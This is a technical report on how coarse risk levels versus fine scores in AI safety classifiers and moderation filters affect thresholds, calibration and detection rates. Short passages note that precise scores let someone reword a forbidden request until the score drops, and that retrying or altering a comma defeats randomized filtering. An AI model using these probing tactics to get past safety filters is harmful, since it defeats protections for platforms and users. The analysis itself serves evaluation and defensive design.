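# Coarse Risk Scores in Safety Classifiers: Effects on Thresholds, Calibration and Probing

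## What a safety classifier's score is for

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or behaviour for risk. Online platforms run these models on posts and images, and companies that offer AI assistants run them on users' requests and the assistants' answers. Someone must choose a threshold, and the system acts on anything that scores at or above it, usually by blocking it or sending it to a human reviewer.

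Some classifiers give a fine score, such as a probability with several decimals, which takes so many values that few cases tie. Others give a coarse score, which takes only a few values, called levels, such as LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, or severities of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Granularity means how many distinct values a score takes and how evenly the cases spread over them. Many providers publish levels even though their systems compute a finer number, or could with little extra work.

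### One message, from score to action

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get into a phone without the passcode. The owner may have forgotten it, or the phone may be stolen. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for such requests. Iris reads the request and the earlier turns of the conversation, then returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 categories of harm. Suppose it returns 0.62 for privacy, 0.35 for illegal activities and almost nothing for the rest. The system compares the highest score with a threshold. Because 0.62 is above the default threshold of 0.5, the system flags the request and a reviewer reads it. If the threshold were 0.7, the system would let the request pass.

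Iris sorts conversations that have already happened, so the main thing its users can do is review them. A live filter can also refuse prompts. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for the Bangla language, refuses a prompt if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it calculates uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely class, and sends the prompt to human review if the uncertainty is at least 0.45. It allows all other prompts. For example, a prompt with an unsafe probability of 0.40 is not refused, but it goes to review if no class has a probability above 0.50.

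According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems may remove a post when their confidence that it breaks the rules is very high, and they send less certain cases to human reviewers. Operators can also keep the same score and change the threshold to suit the setting, as *FlexGuard* (2026) does with cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Measuring the threshold and measuring the score

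The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the system flags. Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris on 1,479 harmful requests, and at one threshold it flagged 1,162 of them, or 78.6%. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. At its default threshold, Iris flagged 199 of 1,716 safe requests, or 11.6%.

The two rates rise and fall together as the threshold moves, so neither means much alone. An operating point is the pair of rates at one threshold. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests when its threshold was set to flag no more than 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when that limit was raised to 10%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the pairs for all thresholds, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

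Harmful messages are usually rare, so even a 5% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If 1,000 in a million messages are harmful, Iris at the 5% operating point would catch about 786 of them but also flag nearly 50,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 65 messages for every harmful one caught. The far left of the ROC curve, where false alarms are few, therefore matters most in practice.

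The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

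A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the messages that score 0.7 should turn out to be harmful. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that put its chance between 40% and 49%, which is 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

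A score can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If one message in ten is harmful, a classifier that gives every message 0.1 agrees with the observed frequency exactly, and it cannot tell any message from any other. This is the coarsest score possible, with a single level. Researchers therefore also use proper scoring rules, which are penalties for probability forecasts that are lowest on average when the forecaster states the true belief. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Lower is better. A score of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the message proves harmful and 0.64 if it proves harmless. (Brier's original version, which Silva Filho and colleagues use, gives twice these figures.)

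The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of harm is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

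Calibration lets an operator calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is, instead of searching for it. The threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from one false alarm and one miss. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. In safety work a miss is often the worse mistake, and a platform that considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a wasted review should act on scores of 0.1 and above. The Brier score accounts for differences in this ratio between operators. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score is proportional to the average harm from mistakes over all possible ratios. An operator whose ratio is fixed and known can ignore most of that average and look at one operating point.

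### What "medium" can mean

So far, this report has treated the score as the probability that content is harmful. The score can also represent how severe the harm would be, or only rank cases.

Google's *Safety settings* guide for its Gemini models compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence may be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader may find the second more severe. A single text can also rate differently on probability and severity. In a sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters*, one answer has a probability score of 0.954 for dangerous content, which Google labels HIGH, and a severity score of 0.434, which it labels MEDIUM. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, by contrast, defines levels by the severity of the consequences of showing the content, so an image labeled MEDIUM may be one that the classifier has identified with near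 certainty.

A bare ranking gives less information than either, because it only puts riskier cases above safer ones and the size of the number has no further meaning. OpenAI's moderation service returns a value between 0 and 1 for each category, but a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes a warning in the company's documentation that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, describes them as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. Even if that confidence were well calibrated, it would not be a probability of harm. The guide's example, a frame from a war film, scores 0.86 for violence, but a film site might not object to it.

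The same word can serve all these purposes because names like "medium" indicate only an order. MEDIUM is above LOW and below HIGH, but the scale is unspecified. On a probability scale, MEDIUM might cover chances from 0.3 to 0.7. On a severity scale, it might cover insults but not threats. In a ranking, it might be the middle third of today's messages, so a message could move from MEDIUM to LOW overnight only because worse ones arrived.

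An operator can check a probability level by measuring what share of MEDIUM messages turn out to be harmful, and can then replace the word with that figure. This method can't calibrate a severity level, so the operator instead checks whether trained readers, following the written definition, would give the same content the same grade. A ranking is enough for a team that can read 500 messages a day and wants the worst 500, but not for deriving a threshold from costs.

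To prevent the most harm, an operator needs to know both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, because a 5% chance of a genuine bomb threat can matter more than a 95% chance of an insult. Meta treats probability and severity as separate factors when it orders its queue for human review, and adds a third, how fast people are sharing the post. If a classifier blends such factors into a single level, the operator can't use that level to distinguish a likely but mild harm from an unlikely but severe one.

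### Where coarseness enters

Coarseness can start in the training labels. Most labelling schemes record only "harmful" or "safe", and a majority vote of three judges gives the same label to a split decision as to a unanimous one. A model can still learn fine scores from coarse labels. If seven in ten messages of one kind are labelled "harmful", a model trained under a proper scoring rule does best by giving that kind 0.7. Ovalle and colleagues trained Iris on 60,361 records with yes-or-no labels and another 106,978 with probabilities from a larger model, and Iris gives fine scores. But yes-or-no labels omit the differences within each class, so they don't directly teach a model to tell a grave case from a mild one, even if its scores have many decimal places.

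The model's own output can be coarse too. Microsoft's image classifier returns four severity levels, and a language model that writes a verdict gives two or three. Engineers can often recover a number from the probability that the model assigns to the verdict word, but in practice that number may still be coarse. Ovalle and colleagues did this with several general-purpose models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught 87.3% of harmful requests when it could flag up to 10% of safe ones, almost level with Iris. With the limit at 5%, it caught 46.6%, against 78.6% for Iris. They attribute the drop to scores that cluster near 0 or 1 in models that reason before they answer. Clustering alone would do no damage if the scores still ranked harmful requests above safe ones, since a threshold can be set at 0.9997 as easily as at 0.5. The loss comes from ties, or from scores near the top that rank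 harmful and safe requests poorly, and the published rates do not show how much each contributes.

Finally, the provider may round a fine score before anyone outside sees it. Google uses the words HIGH and MEDIUM for underlying scores such as 0.954 and 0.434. Microsoft's text classifier uses a scale from 0 to 7, and on request the service merges neighbouring levels, so that 4 and 5 are both returned as 4. This kind of coarseness is the easiest to fix, because the provider already has the finer score and need only publish it. Fixing coarse model output requires reading or training the model differently, and fixing coarse labels requires new labelling.

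### Why recalibration cannot undo rounding

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to fit a rule that converts each raw score into a better probability. If messages that score 0.9 prove harmful only 60% of the time, the rule maps 0.9 to 0.6. Because the rule's only input is the raw score, two messages with the same raw score will also have the same recalibrated score.

Suppose 100 messages are rated MEDIUM. Half have a calibrated fine score of 0.3 and half have 0.6, so on average 15 of the first half and 30 of the second are harmful. Someone who sees only the level can count outcomes and correctly learn that a MEDIUM message has a 0.45 probability of being harmful. With the fine scores, a platform with a review threshold of 0.5 would review the second half and find about 30 harmful messages. With only the level, it must review all 100 or none, and it reviews none because 0.45 is below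 the threshold.

Silva Filho and colleagues split the expected penalty under any proper scoring rule into a calibration loss, which the right rule *g* could bring to zero, and a refinement loss, which arises when cases with different outcomes share a score. In their worked example of ten cases, the Brier score (in the original, doubled version) is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration loss and 0.52 is refinement loss. Even the best possible model would have 0.45 of that refinement loss, because the available features do not fully determine the outcome. The other 0.07 arises because the model gives one score to six cases that could be told apart by their features, and recalibration cannot remove it.

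Ties also restrict which thresholds a platform can use. If it can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless messages, but 6% of them are rated HIGH, the top level, then no threshold lets it flag anything without exceeding its limit. It could flag a random selection of the HIGH messages, but then chance would decide which harmful ones get through. Breaking the ties usefully requires new information, such as a second classifier's score, the sender's history, or the original score if somebody kept it.

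An operator can round a fine score to a level but can't recover the score from the level, so the fine score is always at least as informative. How much more useful it is depends on where the boundaries between levels fall. A platform whose ideal threshold is the point where HIGH begins can make the same decisions with levels as with fine scores. Another platform that uses the same filter but weighs errors differently may make much worse decisions with levels.

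Any case for replacing a fine score with a few levels has to rest on other grounds. A team with few labelled examples may estimate the rate of harmful content at each of three levels more accurately than a full calibration curve. Levels with written definitions might keep their meaning when the underlying model changes, whereas OpenAI warns customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. A precise score also helps an outsider who repeatedly rewords a forbidden request and checks whether the score falls. The question is who gains, and who loses what, when levels replace the score.

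## Four levels or a number: the filters of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Many companies that build products on AI models use a safety classifier from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI instead of training their own, so these vendors decide how much of the score a customer sees. Google's cloud service returns numbers and labels, Microsoft returns grades with written definitions, and OpenAI returns numbers and yes-or-no flags.

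### Google's numbers and labels

Google's cloud filter checks each response from a Gemini model for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, it gives a probability score and a severity score, both between 0 and 1, and labels each score NEGLIGIBLE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.

The customer picks a blocking setting for each kind of harm, and the settings refer only to labels. BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH blocks responses labeled HIGH, BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE also blocks MEDIUM, and BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE lets only NEGLIGIBLE through. By default, a filter set in code blocks a response when either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen label. A filter set in the web console uses only probability. If both are set to block only HIGH, the code filter blocks a response with LOW probability and HIGH severity, while the console filter lets it through.

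Google's sample outputs show how widely scores can vary under one label. One response scores about 0.00002 for sexually explicit content and another scores 0.229. If these are calibrated probabilities, the first response has about one chance in 64,000 of being sexually explicit, and the second has between one in four and one in five. Both are labeled NEGLIGIBLE. A homework app for children might well want to block only the second, but no blocking setting separates the two on probability. Higher up, a score of 0.716 is MEDIUM and a score of 0.954 is HIGH. Google does not publish the score at which MEDIUM becomes HIGH, and these samples show only that it lies between those two values.

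Google also writes that it rounds the scores to one decimal place, although its samples show eight. One sample has a severity of 0.285 with the label LOW and another has 0.308 with the label MEDIUM, but both scores round to 0.3. The two scores are for different kinds of harm, which might have different thresholds. If the thresholds are the same, the filter must assign labels before rounding, and a customer who received only the rounded score could not work out the label from it.

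Customers can get around most of this by writing some code. The filter returns scores for the responses it lets through, so a customer can select BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH and then discard any response that scores above 0.15, or above any other number below the HIGH cut. Allowing some responses labeled HIGH is harder, because the filter deletes the text of any response it blocks. This requires the setting BLOCK_NONE, which turns off blocking but keeps the scores, and Google does not offer it to everyone. The similar setting OFF, the default for recent models, returns no scores.

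Google's simpler interface for developers rates only probability, using the same four words. When it blocks a request, it returns an error with the code "safety" and no number.

### Microsoft's grades and OpenAI's flags

Microsoft defines each of its eight text grades, from 0 to 7, by a description and an example sentence, with no numeric cutoff. Customers can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges adjacent grades. In the self-harm category, the example for grade 2 is a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes. The example for grade 3 is a message from someone who lost a friend to suicide last month, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Both are graded 2 on the shorter scale, but a platform that wants to offer help to the second writer needs to tell them apart. In the violence category, grade 4 includes claims that victims of abuse deserve it, and the shorter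 scale merges it with grade 5, which includes direct instructions for harming particular people.

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, instead labels content as safe, low, medium or high. Several example sentences appear in both of Microsoft's guides, and each has the label it would get under the merging rule, which turns grades 0 and 1 into safe, 2 and 3 into low, and so on. Foundry never filters content labeled safe, so customers can choose from three thresholds or switch the filter off.

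A customer learns more from a clear written definition than from the label MEDIUM alone, but some of Microsoft's definitions are unclear. Microsoft describes grade 2 for hate as content that characterizes identity groups positively, yet its example is "I hate you." In the Foundry guide, Microsoft calls the threshold Low the "least restrictive setting" and High the "most restrictive", but it also says that Low flags everything from low severity upwards and High flags only the worst content. A customer who relied on these labels to choose the strictest filter would get the one that blocks least.

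OpenAI returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each category, plus one overall flag. In the war film example, the violence score of 0.86 raises a flag, but the graphic violence score of 0.377 does not. Each flag is a coarse score with two levels. Because customers also get the category scores, they can ignore the flags and set their own thresholds. OpenAI advises them to treat the results as signals for their own policy.

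OpenAI does not publish the score thresholds at which its moderation model flags content. A contributor to its user forum, in the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, writes that the thresholds are not 0.50 and that OpenAI probably tuned them by hand for each category. OpenAI's most recent description of the model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), includes a table of how well the scores separate violating from harmless text in each category, but no thresholds.

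### What four levels cost under a false alarm limit

None of the three vendors publishes both its cuts and the underlying distribution of scores, so the drawbacks of using levels have to be worked out on an invented filter. Suppose its fine scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for harmless messages and mean 2 for harmful ones, both with standard deviation 1. These are raw scores, so they can be negative or greater than 1. A four-level version of the filter has cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The platform using the filter can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless messages.

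With the fine score, the platform sets its threshold at 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. The threshold is 0.355 standard deviations below the mean of the harmful messages, so 64% of them score above it. With four levels, the platform can choose from only three thresholds.

| What the platform flags | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH only (2.5 and above) | 0.6% | 30.9% |
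| MEDIUM and above (1.5 and above) | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| LOW and above (0.5 and above) | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| Fine score of 1.645 and above | 5.0% | 63.9% |

Flagging MEDIUM and above would exceed the 5% limit on false alarms, so the platform must flag only HIGH. It then detects 31% of harmful messages instead of 64%, and produces only about an eighth of the false alarms the limit allows. The AUC differs little, at 0.90 for the levels and 0.92 for the fine score.

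The loss depends heavily on the false alarm limit. A platform that can tolerate a false alarm rate of 6.7% can flag MEDIUM and above, and it detects as much as it would with the fine score at the same rate. A platform that can tolerate only 6.6% is back to detecting 31%.

The effect of using levels also depends on whether the platform has a strict limit on false alarms. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, distinguish between operators who must stay under a maximum false alarm rate and operators who want to minimize a weighted sum of their errors. Suppose a platform of the second kind considers one extra percentage point of false alarms as bad as 3.6 points of missed harm. Its best threshold on the fine score is again 1.645. With levels, it can flag MEDIUM and above and accept a few more false alarms, and its weighted sum rises by only 1.5%. A platform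 that gives the two rates equal weight loses more by using levels, because its best threshold is 1.0, midway between two cuts. Its weighted sum rises by 18% whichever cut it picks.

So most of the drop from 64% to 31% comes from combining coarse levels with a strict limit. Some limits are strict, as in Provost and Fawcett's example of a workforce that can process only a fixed number of cases, and a team of human reviewers is in that position. But a platform that chose 5% because it was a round number should look at the neighbouring operating points before it attributes the drop to the levels.

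### Flagging part of a level at random

A platform with a strict limit can recover much of the loss by choosing randomly between two thresholds. Provost and Fawcett prove that an operator can reach any point on the straight line between two operating points by tossing a weighted coin for each case to decide which threshold to apply.

In the example, flagging only HIGH messages gives a false alarm rate of 0.62%, which is 4.38 percentage points below the 5% limit. Flagging all MEDIUM messages too would add 6.06 points, so the platform can flag 4.38/6.06 of them, or 72%, picked at random. MEDIUM contains 38.3% of all harmful messages, and 72% of that is 27.7%. Together with the 30.9% in HIGH, the platform detects 58.5% of harmful messages at a false alarm rate of exactly 5%.

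The remaining gap of about five points arises because the coin flags MEDIUM messages at random, catching 72% of the harmful ones and 72% of the harmless ones. A fine threshold of 1.645 also flags 72% of the harmless MEDIUM messages, but it catches 86% of the harmful ones because it flags the messages with the highest scores, where harmful messages are more common.

Statistically this is a good bargain, but it may be unacceptable in moderation. Two people could post the same sentence on the same day, and the platform would remove one post and leave the other, with no reason to give the first author except that the coin came up that way. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, compare this kind of decision to a judge who flips coins. They start from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 member countries,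 and read it as requiring that restrictions on speech follow a rule, treat people impartially and be open to challenge. On their account, a coin flip violates procedural justice even when the outcome happens to be legally correct, because the fault lies in how the judge reached it. (The treaty binds states rather than companies, as they acknowledge, although they argue that platform laws bring companies under its principles indirectly.)

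Gomez and colleagues studied unintended randomness in flagging, not deliberate random flagging. They trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training), and kept the versions that performed about equally well. These models gave conflicting classifications for 34% of the statements in one large dataset. Gomez and colleagues call this randomness partial because the rate differed by type of statement, at 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

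Some of their objections apply less to an open lottery. A platform can announce that it removes 72% of MEDIUM posts at random, so the method need not be secret. The lottery also treats every post within the level alike, although groups whose posts more often land in MEDIUM by mistake would still face more of the false alarms. The objection that no rule distinguishes the removed posts from the others still applies.

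Their experiment also counts against the fine score. If a different seed can reverse a third of the verdicts, then two posts that score 1.66 and 1.63 may fall on different sides of the threshold purely by chance. The fine threshold does at least treat identical posts the same way as long as the model doesn't change.

Whether random selection is fair depends on what happens to a flagged post. If a human reviewer reads it and nothing else happens, the author loses nothing by being picked, and the selection resembles an ordinary audit. If the system removes posts or refuses requests automatically, the selection is directly unfair, and users can also get around it by trying again. When a MEDIUM request has a 28% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is more than 60%. The platform can prevent this by storing its decision for each exact text, but a user can still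 get a new random draw by changing a comma.

### Keeping a label's meaning stable

The example so far assumes that the classifier never changes. But vendors retrain their classifiers, and the best argument for levels is based on this.

Suppose that after an update every score rises by 1. For a customer with a threshold of 1.645 on the fine score, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 26%. If the vendor also raises its three cuts by 1, a customer who blocks content labeled HIGH would see no change. Customers never see the cuts, so the vendor can move them without asking customers to change their settings. According to Google's *Class Likelihood (3.15.0)*, a reference page for its image-analysis service, the labels from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY are "intended to give clients highly stable results across model upgrades".

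Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, illustrates the problem that such labels are meant to solve. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known collection of about 100,000 texts in February 2023, which other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. With the usual threshold of 0.5 both times, the number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Users could not have avoided this by staying on the old version. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions or a list of changes, and announced updates only in an online group, which it said could not cover all of them.

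Levels would not necessarily have helped. The collection originally had 25,000 texts from each quarter of Perspective's scale, which amounts to a four-level score with cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them, the top quarter contained 5,228 texts and the bottom quarter 48,600. If Perspective had returned labels with those fixed cuts, the HIGH group would have shrunk by about four-fifths. Coarse scores stay stable only if the vendor moves the cuts, and to do that well it must know why the scores changed. If the old model scored harmless texts too high, the lower scores are corrections, and lowering the cuts to refill the HIGH group would bring back the old mistakes.

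A vendor that knows how far to move the cuts could also adjust the number. In the example above, if it subtracted 1 from every score before publishing it, customers with fine thresholds would be as safe as customers with labels. OpenAI promised something like this when it released its current model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said that the scores now represented the probability of a violation more accurately and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In its current guide, OpenAI more cautiously warns that customers' own policies may need recalibration. Neither statement has been tested much, because the model OpenAI documented in June 2026 was still the one from September 2024.

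Fixed versions provide more reliable stability, with or without levels. OpenAI lets customers lock in a dated version of its moderation model, so a threshold chosen today gives the same result on the same text next year. Google does not update the cloud filter for a released Gemini model, though it may change the filter for the next one. Both arrangements let customers test a new version and decide when to switch to it. However, a frozen classifier does not learn new slurs and coded language, and Hartmann and colleagues accept this as a good reason for retraining.

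Google promises stable labels for its image service, but its guide to the Gemini filter has no similar assurance that MEDIUM will mean the same for the next model. Two customers have reported that Microsoft's filter changed while their settings did not. In *Updates to content filtering*, Donoher (2025) describes a prompt containing an incident report with descriptions of injuries. The self-harm filter blocked it about 60% of the time in July but consistently let it through a few weeks later. A volunteer moderator, who does not work for Microsoft, replied that the company has no public list of changes to the filter and can adjust the classifiers without changing the version number that customers see. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Lee (2026), of LG Electronics, reports that a request for the latest IT news used to be blocked for "high" violence and now receives only a "low" warning.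 Microsoft's support staff closed the case after reviewing the filter settings and did not say whether the classifier had changed.

Both reports are unconfirmed, and if the classifier did change, it probably improved, since a question about IT news is not violent. But for HIGH to keep its meaning as the classifier improves, some texts must lose that label. A customer who sees the same texts move from HIGH to LOW cannot tell from that alone whether the vendor corrected an error or loosened the filter. Lee asked Microsoft which it was. To find out without the vendor's help, a customer needs a set of examples whose correct labels it already knows.

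### Choosing a level without labelled data

Levels are supposed to spare customers the work of testing thresholds. A small company with no labelled examples can read that HIGH produces few false alarms, select it and start using the filter the same day. The company could not interpret a threshold of 0.716 until someone had run labelled examples through the filter.

Google and Microsoft both advise customers to test their filter settings. Google's *Model Armor overview*, a guide to a service that screens the prompts and responses of any company's language models, describes three settings in words. High, the strictest requirement, flags content only with "near-certainty of a violation" and has a "very low" risk of false positives. The risk is moderate for "medium and above" and high for "low and above". Google tells customers always to test their settings on a representative set of prompts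 and responses that includes known good and bad examples. It suggests starting in a mode that records what the filter would have blocked but lets it through. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* encourages customers to experiment with severity levels for their own use case, and a separate troubleshooting guide recommends trying different thresholds after a confirmed error.

The worked example shows why the descriptions are not enough. A false alarm rate of 0.6% could reasonably be called "very low" and one of 6.7% "moderate", but a platform with a 5% limit could not tell from the word "moderate" that the second setting would exceed it. The descriptions are even less informative about missed harm. On Google's page about the Gemini filter, the console's name for blocking only HIGH is "Block few", but according to a note beside the code, the same setting blocks most of the content classified as dangerous.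 These could both be true if dangerous responses are rare and nearly all of them score HIGH. In the worked example, however, the top level contains fewer than a third of the harmful messages. A customer with no labelled data cannot find out which of these cases its filter resembles.

A description is still a reasonable place to start, and comparing three settings still takes less data than placing a threshold anywhere on a continuous scale. Vendors could reduce the work further by publishing the false alarm and detection rates for each label, since they already have labelled data. The guides from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI do not give these rates. Even if they did, the rates would describe the vendor's test set. A company like Donoher's, whose ordinary business is incident reports about injuries, should expect more false alarms for self-harm than a shoe shop using the same setting.

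## Three labels or a 0–100 score: Qwen3Guard and FlexGuard

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI keep their classifiers private, so outsiders can only guess how those classifiers assign levels to text. Guard models, which are safety classifiers built on language models, are often easier to examine because many developers publish the model and describe its training. Platforms disagree about what is harmful, and two guard models handle this in opposite ways. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. FlexGuard, from ByteDance and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, gives text a score from 0 to 100.

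### How Qwen3Guard gets its middle label

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is judged differently across applications. Few of the 1.19 million training examples had this label, so the team had to add it. They split the data in half and trained two models on the first half, one strict and one loose. Both models then classified the second half, and the team labelled every example on which their labels differed as controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

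The strict and loose models differ in the mix of safe and unsafe examples they were trained on, and the team contradicts itself about which mix makes a model stricter. It first writes that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, but a few lines later it describes the strict model as the one trained on extra safe examples.

The first statement is correct. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives a message a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds of unsafe from 1:1 to 1:2, so a model trained on that mix gives the message a probability of 0.33 and predicts safe. The strict model must therefore be the one trained with extra unsafe examples. The mistake in the text doesn't affect the labels, because a message the models disagree on is labeled controversial whichever model is called strict.

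The same arithmetic shows that "controversial" is roughly the middle band of a probability score, although the team presents its three labels as levels of severity. If one model trains on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones and the other on the reverse, they disagree about messages that a balanced model would score between 1/3 and 2/3. The team tuned the actual mixes on validation data, so the real band may be wider or narrower.

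The two meanings coincide when the model is unsure because annotators judge that kind of content differently, but they differ when the text itself is ambiguous. For example, a message that could be a joke between friends or a real threat belongs in the middle band, even though most platforms would agree that the joke is fine and the threat is not.

### Strict mode, loose mode and the average of 90

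Three labels allow two thresholds. In strict mode, a platform treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode it treats it as safe. The Qwen team compares the modes by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. These are the F1 scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on seven sets of English prompts:

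| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The best mode depends on how strict the test's labels are. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have permissive labels, so loose mode does better on them by more than 12 points. Aegis has stricter labels, and strict mode does better on it by 15 points.

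The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard, using whichever mode scores better on each benchmark. PolyGuard, which has only one setting, averages 87.0, slightly higher than either Qwen3Guard mode on its own. On English responses, Qwen3Guard leads even without switching modes. Its strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard.

The 90.0 is somewhat informative, because each benchmark has its own policy and a platform that knows its own policy can choose a mode to match. But the platform would have to know which mode suits it, whereas the team chose by looking at the test results. The rival models were also scored without a choice of mode, although an operator could usually adjust their thresholds too.

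The team also trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version without the middle label, which averages 85.8 over the same seven benchmarks. With the middle label, a model of the same size averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when using the better mode for each benchmark. The third label therefore helps by adding a second threshold, which gains a platform between three and four points if it knows when to use each mode. It does not make the model better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Changing the training mix has much the same effect as moving a threshold, so a two-label model with an adjustable threshold might have gained as much, but the team did not test this.

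Another Alibaba group reran both modes for *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on its own guard model. On ten sets of ordinary prompts, the modes again nearly tied, at 77.7 for strict and 78.1 for loose. On prompts in many languages, however, strict mode averaged 85.7 and loose mode 65.8. On prompts designed to get around safety rules, strict mode averaged 93.7 and loose mode 78.6. A platform that expects such prompts has a good reason to choose strict mode. Testers sometimes use only that mode. For example, *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for models that handle both text and images, compares it with Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which reduces the three labels to two.

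### The thresholds between the two modes

The two modes can give very different results. When Ovalle and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on the same requests as Iris, strict mode flagged 29.3% of the safe ones and loose mode flagged 5.9%. Some of the safe requests were deliberately borderline, so both rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. The published F1 scores imply detection rates of about 86% for strict mode and 50% for loose mode.

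A platform that can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of safe requests can't use either mode. If it can tolerate 10%, it must use loose mode and miss half of the harmful requests. This real guard model has the same problem as the invented four-level filter.

Ovalle and colleagues also recovered a finer score from the probability that Qwen3Guard assigns to the label "unsafe". Thresholding that score catches 47.1% of harmful requests at the 5% limit and 61.9% at the 10% limit, where choosing randomly between the two modes would catch about 57%. The finer score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but the platform must run the model in a way that exposes them.

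### How FlexGuard learns a score from 0 to 100

The ByteDance and Hong Kong researchers' test set, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses. Human annotators sorted them into five tiers of severity, working from a language model's suggestions. Half are Benign, and the rest are split equally among Low, Moderate, High and Extreme. Three regimes represent platforms of different strictness. A strict platform accepts only Benign content, a moderate one also accepts Low, and a loose one accepts everything up to Moderate.

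To train a model that could serve all three, *FlexGuard* needed examples with severity scores, but most public training sets have only safe or unsafe labels. It therefore had a large language model rate each example from 0 to 100, using a rubric with 20 points for each tier. For responses about violence, the rubric puts an angry wish to hit someone at 25–30, a vague threat of revenge at 45–50 and a full plan with a weapon, time and place at 90–100.

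Under the rubric, this judge first chooses a tier and starts from its midpoint (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90). It then adds up to 8 points for how concentrated the harmful content is, 3 for each major risk factor and up to 3 for how much of the text is harmful. It subtracts points for mitigating factors.

The researchers then rescaled the scores to agree with the original labels, compressing the scores of examples labelled safe into 0–40 and those of examples labelled unsafe into 40–100. A raw score of 50 becomes 20 for an example labelled safe and 70 for one labelled unsafe. This leaves the Low tier (20–40) with only examples that the original dataset labelled safe but the judge scored above 50. Rescaling still raised the judge's agreement with human annotators, from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses.

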